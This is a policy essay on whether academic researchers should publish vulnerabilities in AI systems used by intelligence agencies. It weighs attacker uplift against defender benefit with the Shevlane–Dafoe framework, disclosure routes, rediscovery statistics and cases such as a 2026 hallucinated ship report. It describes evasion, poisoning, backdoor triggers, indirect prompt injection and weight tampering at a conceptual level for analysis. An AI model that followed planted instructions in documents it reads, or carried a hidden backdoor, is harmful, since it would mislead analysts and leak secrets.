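# Publishing Research on AI Vulnerabilities in Intelligence Work: National Security Risks and the Duties of Academic Researchers

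## AI in intelligence work and the ways it can be made to fail

Intelligence agencies collect, sort and analyse information to help a state make decisions about its security. They do most of this work in secret and now use artificial intelligence at every step. Like all AI systems, the ones they use have weaknesses. An AI vulnerability is a property of an AI system, its data or its hardware that lets someone make the system fail, leak information or follow instructions from the wrong party. Much of what is known about these weaknesses comes from university researchers who publish openly. Their papers are available both to a system's operator and to the operator's adversaries, meaning the state services and other groups that would exploit the weakness. Who counts as an adversary depends on whose system it is. What researchers ought to publish, when, and whom they ought to tell first depend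 a good deal on what these systems do and how they fail.

### What agencies use AI for

An intelligence agency collects far more speech, text and imagery than its staff can review, so software processes the material first. The software transcribes and translates recorded speech, ranks intercepted messages by likely interest and marks vehicles or buildings on satellite images. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, arrived later. They summarise large sets of documents and answer analysts' typed questions.

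Some of the early use of AI in intelligence work is public. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, described a 2019 operation against fentanyl trafficking in which a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to write evidence summaries. The operation found twice as many suspect companies as human analysts had found alone, and 400% more people. The CIA was by then using older language software for translation and for night-time alerts. The alerts could not describe the events, which were classified, so analysts had to come in to look. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies had Osiris, a CIA-built assistant that wrote annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available material and answered follow-up questions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies imagery, was asking industry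 for a model that analysts could question about pictures in plain speech. Its director of innovation said that the government had modelled and labelled only about 3% of the planet.

Osiris ran on open material, but the same kind of tool has since moved onto secret networks. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the US Department of War (the former Department of Defense) announced on 1 May 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy their most capable AI on its classified networks to help staff combine data and understand a situation faster. The department also opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform, to military staff around the end of 2025. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* lists research, document formatting and the analysis of video and imagery among the platform's advertised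 uses.

Other states also want AI for intelligence work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 to identify its priorities for AI in intelligence, surveillance, targeting and other fields. The PLA may not yet have what it requested. The Chinese firm Jing'an may also have overstated its abilities when it claimed in a social media post to have located more than 100 US warships within days by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials and former analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they doubted such firms could penetrate stealth communications, though the intent worried them. For researchers, the accuracy of the firm's claim matters less than the fact that rival states want the same capabilities. Publishing a weakness in software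 that analyzes satellite images harms any intelligence service that relies on it and helps that service's rivals.

### The classes of vulnerability

The usual vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and what the attacker wants, knows and controls. It distinguishes predictive AI, which assigns a label or a score, from generative AI, which produces text or images. Intelligence agencies use both, often in sequence, with a predictive filter choosing the material that a language model then summarises.

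An evasion attack targets a trained model that is already in use. The attacker alters an input so that it looks the same to a person but the model classifies it differently. If a model *f* labels an image *x* correctly, the attacker supplies a similar image *x′* for which *f(x′)* differs from *f(x)*. An agency that counts missile launchers in satellite images can miss one as a result. The finished table does not show the omission, so an analyst may well conclude that no launcher was there.

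Poisoning corrupts a model during training, through the data it learns from. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning spoils its output only on a few chosen subjects, which is probably worse for an intelligence service. Staff soon stop using a tool that is bad at everything, but they may keep relying on a model that has learned a false history of one shell company if it summarizes all the others well. Models that learn from the open web are the most exposed, because an adversary can publish pages there.

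NIST's taxonomy treats the backdoor as a form of poisoning. The attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, a pattern that ordinary inputs almost never contain. The model performs normally on other inputs and passes its acceptance tests, but when the trigger appears it produces the output the attacker chose. A warning system with a backdoor could work through years of exercises and then fail to report a real attack.

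Prompt injection is possible because language models receive the operator's instructions and the material to be read as one stream of text, so a sentence inside a document can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places it in a web page, email or file that the system later reads. Intelligence work largely consists of reading other people's documents, and some of those people expect this and could plant instructions in them. An injected instruction might make a summary omit an important paragraph. If the assistant can also search databases and send messages, the instruction might cause it to leak secret material.

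In an extraction attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to steal information. The attacker may recover pieces of the training data or of connected documents, or establish that a particular record was among them. Such leaks could reveal whom an agency watches and, by inference, how it gets its information. The attacker may also collect enough answers to build a working copy of the model, then use the copy to practice evasion in private. Data can also leak within an agency, because a model can contain personal data that the officer using it has no authority to see. John Beieler, the AI lead at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Bajak in 2024 that no known method could delete an item from a language model and guarantee that it was gone.

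An attacker can tamper with a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone who can write to the file or memory that holds the weights can change the model's behaviour directly, without altering any data. NIST's scheme places this under an attacker's control of the model and under the supply chain, since most agencies get their models from someone else. Attackers can also reach a model through the hardware it runs on, as the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated in research that Scripps News carried in 2026. Every product that passes through the altered model becomes suspect. Checking the source documents for forgery would not expose the fault, because the documents are genuine.

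The classes of attack differ greatly in the access they require. An adversary can attempt evasion or indirect prompt injection from a distance, by placing something where the agency's sensors or collectors will pick it up. Poisoning requires patience and some idea of where the training data comes from. To change a model's weights, an adversary needs access to a supplier's systems or the data centre, and an intelligence service with that access already has other options. Other things being equal, more parties can therefore use a published finding on evasion than one on changing weights.

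### The false report of spring 2026

AI can also fail without an attacker. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to act on it.

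The claim began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Officials looked harder at the intelligence only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They then learned how the analyst had produced it, and the boarding did not take place.

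Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives CNN's count of sources for each part of the account. Four people said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. The most quoted phrase, that the report "almost started a war", comes from one person. All the sources were anonymous, the Pentagon did not respond, and the many retellings add no independent confirmation. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

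News reports also differ slightly on whose mistake it was. Most attribute the misidentified cargo to the chatbot, but the summary line of the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both seem right, since a language model produced a fluent but false statement, called a hallucination, and a person passed it on without checking it adequately.

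None of this reporting suggests an attack. CNN's later story, carried by Scripps News, used the ship as its example of unreliability in models that nobody is suspected of tampering with. The incident is therefore not evidence that published vulnerability research has helped an attacker. The reporting does show how one false output put aircraft in the air. An adversary who planted a false output could cause the same response, and could also choose the ship and the week.

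### What sets intelligence use apart

Banks and hospitals also use vulnerable AI, and banks do not publish how their fraud filters work either. Intelligence work is unusual because it combines five features that are each found elsewhere.

Agencies keep much of their use of AI secret. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak in 2024 that Osiris used models from several commercial providers. He would not name them, or say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. The Pentagon now names its suppliers, but not which model does which job, and in the ship case even CNN's sources could not settle which chatbot the analyst had used. A researcher who finds a weakness in a public model therefore cannot tell whether an agency depends on that model, and cannot safely assume that none does. A former senior US official told CNN, in a remark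 that Israel National News repeats, that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". This is the claim of one anonymous source, though the agreements with eight commercial suppliers also suggest it. If the official is right, many papers about commercial chatbots unintentionally describe secret ones too.

AI systems used in intelligence work also face state opponents. A criminal who attacks a commercial AI system mostly wants quick money, but a state service has a budget, specialists and time, and can hold a weakness in reserve for years. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how the People's Liberation Army trains its forces in what it calls counter-AI warfare. Troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, which NIST calls evasion. They also learn to feed bad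 data into an opponent's systems, which NIST calls poisoning if the data reaches a model in training. The army also drills its own teams to notice when their machines are wrong. This is evidence of training and intent, but it does not establish that the methods work against a fielded American system, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it if they did. Deception was part of intelligence work before AI. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone else keeps stealing pieces and slipping in pieces from a different puzzle.

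A researcher may also have no one to report a flaw to. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately notifies those who can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed time, requires the finder to know who they are. Software companies commonly publish an address for security reports, but an agency is unlikely to publish one for a system it does not acknowledge using. The company that made the underlying model may accept a report, but it may not know how its government customer has set the model up, or may not be free to discuss it.

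Researchers outside an intelligence agency cannot test its classified systems, which limits what they can claim in a paper. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. University researchers have less than black-box access to an agency's classified assistant because they cannot query it, so they work on stand-ins such as public models and image sets. The agency's version may have further training and filters that defeat the published attack, or links to databases and tools that make the same weakness more damaging. Neither the author nor the peer reviewers can find out which, so a paper's statement about "implications for national security" is an extrapolation that could overstate or understate the risk. An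 adversary also has to extrapolate, unless its spies have obtained better information about the system.

Finally, a wrong output can enter a decision unnoticed. When a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, a customer eventually complains, but the reader of an intelligence report often has no clearance for the underlying material and has to trust the format. In the ship case, the second use of AI seems to have done as much harm as the first, because it made a chatbot's answer look like ordinary reporting. Mulchandani had said two years earlier that analysts must be able to mark with certainty where information comes from, and it seems the recipients could not do so here. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost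 Started A War'* adds that some officials said analysts were under pressure to work faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts were too trusting. One source also said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, though nobody has published a count. Officials did catch the false report before anyone boarded the ship, but they caught it late, and a deliberate falsehood would presumably come with better supporting detail than an accidental one.

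These features vary from system to system. The CIA spoke openly about Osiris, which ran on unclassified data, so a researcher who found a flaw in one of the commercial models it used would have known that the flaw had some relevance to the agency. All five features may fully apply to a target-recognition model on a classified network.

### How a finding becomes public

Academic findings on AI vulnerabilities reach the public mainly by five routes, which differ in how much stands between the author and the reader and in how much the author can withdraw afterwards.

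| Route | What comes before release | What the author can undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint (a paper that its author posts before peer review) | A light check by the server, usually a matter of days | The author can mark it as withdrawn, but earlier versions commonly stay on view |
| Conference paper | Months of peer review | Very little; a retraction adds a notice and seldom removes the text |
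| Code | Nothing; the author uploads it | The author can delete the original, but not the copies that others have made |
| Talk | Selection by a committee, with a title and abstract on the programme beforehand | Everything until the talk begins, and perhaps the recording after it |
| Thesis repository (a university library's online collection) | Examination, then deposit | The library can close the file, but copies may survive in search indexes and other collections |

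Each of these is fully reversible before release. After release, reversibility depends on how many people copied the paper in the first days, which an author cannot find out. A state service that follows the field would presumably save new papers as they appear. Withdrawing a paper may then keep its finding from later readers while the most capable reader still has it, which is close to the opposite of what the author intended.

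Peer review delays public release less than the table implies. Many authors post a preprint on the day they submit to a conference, and some venues, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations, put submissions on the open web during review. By the time a reviewer raises a concern about misuse, the paper may have been public for months. Talks disclose less, but even if the speaker cancels, a specialist can sometimes learn from the title and abstract that a certain class of system has a certain kind of weakness, and so where to look.

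A competent reader needs time and skill to rebuild a result described in a paper, and working code removes most of that work. Code is also routinely copied, because software-sharing platforms encourage users to make their own versions, and those copies remain if the original is taken down. An author who is unsure about a finding can publish the paper and hold back the code, but it makes little sense to release the code and hold back the paper.

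The thesis repository is the slowest of the five routes and the easiest to close, since the university controls both the release date and access to the file. That control helps only if the finding first appears in the thesis. In computer science it often does not, because a doctoral thesis commonly gathers papers that the student has already posted, presented and released with code, and restricting the thesis does not withdraw them. A master's thesis is more likely to contain a result that has appeared nowhere else.

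## What a published finding gives an adversary

The harm a published finding can do depends largely on whether it tells an adversary something new. A hostile intelligence service that reads a new paper on fooling image-recognition software may learn something, or its own staff may have worked out the same method two years earlier. Attacker uplift is what a publication lets an adversary do that it could not otherwise have done as soon or as cheaply.

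Uplift is narrower than dual use. Research is dual use if it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends, and nearly all work on AI vulnerabilities qualifies because testing a system and attacking it require much the same knowledge. Misuse is the harmful act itself. A paper can be dual use for decades without anyone misusing it. Even if someone does misuse it, the paper gave them no uplift if an older one would have served as well.

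*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines a broader term, "information hazard," as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be detailed, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen (a data hazard), or it can be a general idea that a capable developer can work out in detail (an idea hazard). Even information that is already public can pose a risk. An adversary has to search through countless possible ways of doing harm to find the good ones, so an author who points to the most promising creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A survey that ranks the known weaknesses of language models could do this without reporting any new results. Secrecy carries a similar risk, since an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

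Bostrom uses the term "enemy hazard" for the risk that an opponent grows stronger by learning something, and his main example is national security. He suggests that the United States might hold back from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons because it relies so heavily on electronics that its adversaries would gain more from them. By the same reasoning, the state whose agencies depend most on AI has the most to lose when a weakness in AI becomes public, and the most to gain from fixing it. Bostrom catalogues hazards but does not weigh them against the benefits of the same information.

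### The Shevlane-Dafoe framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to make that comparison. They were responding to a dispute that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether arguments that work for software also work for AI.

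Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. An attacker might discover it independently or get it from another attacker. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this from the decision. They want authors to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. That rule is sensible for a conference or a university, which sets policy for many people, but harder on a doctoral student, who controls one paper and may lose credit for it in order to delay the finding's publication by a month.

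To use a published finding, an attacker must notice the paper, understand it and apply it, and the paper may supply only a small part of what an attack requires. Defensive research can also help attackers, because they can learn what to avoid from the design of a detection system.

Together, these two factors imply that the most capable attackers gain little because they could have made the discovery themselves, and the least capable because they cannot use it. Most of the benefit goes to attackers in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the author releases. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very strong attackers, while working code helps weak ones, and trained model weights help those who cannot afford the training. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before language models could produce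 much working code, and such models have presumably brought less skilled attackers into the zone.

Publication can also help defenders, if it tells them something they didn't already know. A warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, but news of a particular weakness is very useful when a system has many hidden ones. The benefit also depends on whether defenders can understand the result and how many more people will start looking for a solution after reading it.

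Learning about a weakness helps defenders only if a fix exists and can reach them. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in lock systems where one master key opens every door in a building. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

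### Why the balance may differ between software and AI

For ordinary software, these factors tend to make publication help defenders more than attackers, provided the vendor is warned first. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

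Shevlane and Dafoe think AI differs from computer security because its misuse often exploits social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no vendor can patch. Detectors offer limited protection. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered its output with a detector and found that the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also require someone to monitor ordinary calls, and it would flag some genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

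Most of their examples concern AI used as a weapon, so their conclusion needs adjusting for papers on AI vulnerabilities, where AI is the target. An agency's image classifier is a digital system that its operator can change centrally, and in that respect it is more like software than like the public's trust in voices.

Several AI vulnerabilities lie in the fundamentals of the system, which makes them harder to fix than superficial flaws. Prompt injection is one, because language models do not keep instructions separate from the documents they process. An operator can filter suspicious text and limit what the model may do, but cannot remove the problem by correcting a line of code. Similarly, a classifier retrained on known evasion attacks remains open to others. An altered file of model weights is closer to an ordinary software flaw, since the operator can compare it with a trusted copy and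 restore it. Each class of attack therefore needs a separate judgement, and a general claim that AI research favours attackers or defenders is not much use to someone with a particular paper to publish.

### A worked comparison

The invented numbers below illustrate the trade-off, with the possible harm set at 100. The attacker's gain is the chance that the attacker would not otherwise have the finding, times the chance that it can use the finding, times the harm. The defender's gain is the chance that the defender learns of the weakness only from the paper, times the chance that it can repair the weakness, times the same harm.

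| Invented case | Attacker's gain | Defender's gain | Better for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair likely | 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 | Publish |
| Repair unlikely | 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 | Withhold |
| Repair likely, adversary less likely to have the finding | 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 | Withhold, narrowly |

With the other numbers as in the first row, the verdict changes when the chance of repair falls below 0.32. The size of the harm does not affect the verdict, because it multiplies both sides, but a harm of 1,000 would make a mistake ten times as harmful.

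The last row shows why it is hard to settle a real case with this calculation. It differs from the first only in the chance that the adversary already knows the weakness, which is 60% rather than 80%. Hardly anyone outside the adversary's service could estimate that chance so precisely. The calculation is more useful for finding which guess the decision depends on.

The sum also leaves out time. An adversary may be able to use a finding the week it appears, while a repair takes months, yet the sum counts both in full. It treats the chances on each side as independent, but an adversary too weak to discover a flaw is also less likely to be able to exploit it, which is the reason for the Goldilocks zone. It includes only one adversary and one defender, although a single paper reaches many of each. And it compares publication only with silence, leaving out the option of warning the defender privately.

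Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, economic growth and more civilian control over science. They accept that these could outweigh a loss of security. In intelligence work, one such benefit is public knowledge of how often software that helps select people for surveillance is likely to be wrong. This can be a large benefit even when the agency has no fix to make.

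### States and criminals

A state service is more likely than a criminal group to have a finding before it is published, because it can employ its own researchers and may have a legal right to other people's results. China requires companies and researchers to report software vulnerabilities to the government before they notify the public, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. When a researcher in China later publishes such a flaw, the Chinese state already knows about it, but other readers may not. The rule was written for software flaws, and it is less clear how far it covers general weaknesses in how AI models behave.

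Criminal groups have fewer researchers than intelligence services, but they can buy methods from one another, so what one group knows may soon reach the rest. Intelligence services have good reason to keep their discoveries from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable state, since many other attackers have less talent and computing power. They add that a state able to rebuild a model from a paper may not have been able to come up with the idea itself.

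Large intelligence services and criminal groups can do different things with a paper. A service whose spies have found out which model an agency uses can turn a general result into an attack on that system. A criminal group mostly wants an attack that already works. Releasing the code therefore helps criminals more than it helps a large service, while publishing a new idea helps the service more. Smaller states with competent engineers but little research of their own probably gain the most from publication.

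Publication is more valuable to the defender in one way when the adversary is a state. Criminals use a weakness repeatedly, and their victims notice the losses. If an intelligence service holds a weakness in reserve, the target has no losses to notice, so an academic paper may be the only warning it gets. However, repairs probably help less against a state. A criminal who meets a repaired system can look for an easier victim, whereas an intelligence service wants a particular agency's secrets and will look for a way around the repair or go back to bribing people.

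### Hard to discover, easy to reproduce

Paul Scharre, who directed the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offered a simpler test in 2018. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* paraphrases him as saying that one reason to suppress a harmful finding would be that it was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, also supported withholding findings in rare cases and accepted that this would slow research. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wanted researchers to publish even potentially harmful work and to discuss the technologies or policies that could reduce the harm.

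Scharre's criterion covers both factors in the attacker's gain, because an adversary probably lacks a finding that is hard to discover and can probably use one that is easy to reproduce. If both probabilities are 0.9 in the illustrative calculation, the attacker's gain is 81, about five times the figure in the first row of the table.

The criterion does not mention the defender, who probably lacks a hard-to-discover finding too. If the defender has the same 0.9 chance of learning about it only from the paper, its gain is 90 times the chance of repair, and publication does more good than harm only when the chance of repair is above 0.9. Few repairs are that certain, so the criterion gives the right answer in most such cases, although it does not include this reason. When a complete repair is ready, there is little reason to withhold the finding.

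Judging a finding's risk by how hard it is to discover and how easy it is to reproduce is difficult in practice. An author who spent three years on a result will naturally think it hard to discover, but another group with a better starting point might need three weeks, and evidence on how often people rediscover the same flaw is mixed. Ease of reproduction is simpler to check, because the author can give a colleague a draft and see how long the work takes. But reviewers also want papers to be easy to reproduce, so applying the criterion strictly would penalise authors for documenting their methods well.

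### The mosaic effect

Scharre's test also misses findings that are easy to discover one at a time. Harmless public facts can become sensitive when someone puts them together, which is called the mosaic effect. A procurement notice might name the company that supplies an agency with a language model. A job advertisement might mention the kind of document the agency feeds into it, and a conference paper might describe a weakness in that company's models when they read such documents. None of the three texts reveals a secret, but someone who reads all three knows roughly where the agency is vulnerable.

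A paper can help an adversary even if everything in it was already public, so prior publication is only a partial defence. The adversary may have had access to every piece without making the connection, and the paper saves it the work of putting them together. This help is modest for a large intelligence service, whose staff assemble scattered facts for a living, but greater for a group without such staff. Researchers have combined public information about physical infrastructure in this way. Sean Gorman's doctoral dissertation caused alarm by mapping American fibre-optic cables from public sources, and a paper on the US power grid caused similar alarm a few years later.

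### The power-grid paper of 2009

Jian-Wei Wang and Li-Li Rong, of Dalian University of Technology in China, published *Cascade-based attack vulnerability on the US power grid* in the journal *Safety Science*. CPS-VO's *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid*, a notice on a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, dates its online publication to 16 March 2009. In a cascading failure, one component fails and shifts its load onto others, which may fail in turn. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid* reports that Wang used publicly available information to model how the parts of the West Coast grid connect, and that he and a colleague examined how a major outage in one part would affect its neighbours.

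The paper came up in Congress a year later, on 10 March 2010, at a U.S. House committee hearing that dealt mostly with Google, internet censorship and Chinese cyber espionage. One witness was Larry Wortzel, a former army intelligence officer and a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, who was giving his own views. Representative Ed Royce of California cited a passage in Wortzel's written testimony and said that researchers in Dalian had published a paper on how to attack a small part of the US grid so that the entire West Coast grid would fail. He then quoted a general who had compared the effects of a cyber attack to those of a weapon of mass destruction, and asked whether the White House had been wise to make China a lower intelligence priority. Wortzel answered that China should be the top priority, and neither man asked in that exchange whether the paper's model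 was any good.

The allegation implied that the authors had written a workable plan of attack. IT World Canada reported that the research aimed to study potential weak spots in the grid. The word "attack" in the title is weak evidence of such a plan, since network scientists routinely use it for the deliberate removal of part of a network. American researchers who criticised this kind of model also tested networks against "directed attacks". A government that wanted to exploit such a weakness would have had reason to keep the paper out of an international journal, where the grid's operators could read it. The Chinese military could still have been interested in the paper, since it could read the journal too.

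The second implication has less support. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) examined models that represent a grid as points and connecting lines. They used three measures of how power networks respond to random failures and directed attacks. Two of them, typical path length and loss of connectivity between points, used only the pattern of connections. The third was the size of the resulting blackout. They concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability from its pattern of connections alone can be misleading. Current spreads over all the available paths according to physical laws, so a fault can overload a distant line and spare the one next to it.

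Paul Hines told Power Magazine that some modellers had become so fascinated by abstract networks that they "ignored the physics of how things actually work", and he named the Dalian paper's model in *Safety Science* as an example. That October, ScienceDaily (2010) presented his study as an answer to the testimony and an explanation of why terrorists would find it hard to bring down the US grid. Hines and his colleagues concluded more narrowly that abstract network models can mislead under some circumstances, and they called for more comparisons with realistic models. They did not establish that a small attack could never cause a large blackout.

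By the framework's factors, the paper seems to give an attacker little uplift. The data were public, and so was research on the general problem. *Vulnerability Assessment for Cascading Failures* (Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2008) had already reviewed several families of methods for assessing how failures spread through a grid. An attacker would still have needed a way to disable real equipment, which an abstract model does not provide. If the model's targets were wrong, an attacker who relied on it would have wasted the effort. Such a false result falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. Assembling the public data into one model may have saved a weaker group some work, though Hines's criticism casts doubt on whether the model was useful.

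Defenders gained something from the publication, though it is hard to say how much. In Internet News' *U.S. Reviewing Cyber Threat to Power Grid*, a spokesman for the US Department of Homeland Security said the department would examine how realistic the model was and what could protect the grid. The department was already developing superconducting equipment to stop surges from spreading between parts of a grid, and hoped to begin a trial in New York City in 2010, so it already knew of the general danger. Open publication also let Hines examine the model and criticise it by name. The hearing brought the paper to people who would not have read *Safety Science*, so if the work did contain a usable idea, Royce and Wortzel added to the attention hazard.

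HSToday's *China Is Studying How to Hack and Crash Our Power Grids* has since made a broader version of the accusation, collecting statements from Chinese papers on finding critical points in a grid, simulating failures and feeding false data to control systems. It grants that the intent of the studies is debatable but maintains that "the content itself is not". The quotations establish what the researchers studied, but showing uplift would also require evidence that the methods work on a real grid and that an attacker could not have got them as soon or as cheaply elsewhere.

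## Whether open publication makes these systems safer

The case for publishing weaknesses in AI systems comes from computer security and has four premises:

1. Capable adversaries will find the weakness anyway.
2. Secrecy does not last, so withholding a finding only delays its spread.
3. Defenders act only on what researchers publish.
4. Someone can repair the weakness.

The first two premises imply that publication does little harm, and the last two that it does some good. These are roughly the factors that Shevlane and Dafoe weigh. The argument can hold even if its premises are somewhat weak. If repair is quick and certain, it matters less whether the adversary would have found the flaw anyway. But if nobody can repair the flaw, the first two premises can show at most that publication does no harm.

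### Finding the weakness anyway

Nobody outside a hostile intelligence service can count the weaknesses it has found. Researchers instead measure independent rediscovery, in which someone finds the same flaw without having seen the first finder's work. Two groups published estimates for ordinary software in 2017, and their estimates differed widely.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the bug records of two browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties reported it before a fix became public, and 340 flaws (12.7%) met that definition.

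| Software | Years | Flaws | Flaws with more than one finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These counts are probably too low. People stop reporting a flaw once a fix is out, and a criminal who finds one does not report it. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records. Less serious flaws seem to attract more finders. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug hunters, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. A few bug hunters inflate the counts by reporting the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards.

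In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of 207 zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. They estimated a 5.7% chance per year that an outsider would find and disclose such a flaw, according to CyberScoop. The studies differ more over shorter periods. After three months, RAND's figure was under 1%, compared with 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

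Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each study examined. RAND's source had collected flaws for use in attacks, and Ablon and Bogart thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. Attackers prefer flaws that will stay secret, so these were presumably obscure. Bug hunters search the same popular programs, often with the same tools and for the same rewards. The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw with two independent reporters, while RAND counted only cases in which a flaw from its private stock turned up in public. RAND's sample was small, with accurate dates for only about 127 flaws, and outsiders cannot check it because the data remain private.

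Neither study measured the chance that a rival intelligence service finds a flaw and keeps quiet, which the premise depends on. RAND's method would miss such a case. A little direct evidence comes from a leak by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which released hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Attackers had already used one of five serious flaws in the release, and the vendor had fixed it. Herr and colleagues give this as a rediscovery rate of 20% but advise scepticism, because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock leaked.

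In the first version of *Taking Stock*, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock of undisclosed flaws. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government keeps secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed that passage in October because no public research shows how the flaws an agency keeps differ from other flaws.

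Taken at face value, the 2017 rates count against the premise. The worked comparison above assumed an 80% chance that the adversary already had the finding. With the other numbers unchanged, publication is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 62.5%, and the highest rate for any program in either study is 21.9%, for Android. A large state service searches harder than a bug hunter does, so its rate is probably higher, but it would have to be almost three times the Android rate.

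A low rate of rediscovery also weakens the case for looking for flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that finding and patching flaws had little long-term benefit. If attackers would probably never have found a flaw, repairing it removes little danger, while announcing it endangers every machine whose owner is slow to install the repair. Supporters of openness therefore need the rate to be high, so that publishing a flaw adds little danger and repairing it is worthwhile. A reply to Rescorla that counted shared credits in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 found a rate of just under 8%.

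### AI-assisted searching in 2026

Both 2017 estimates predate the use of large language models to find bugs. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites a count by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The rise began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations.

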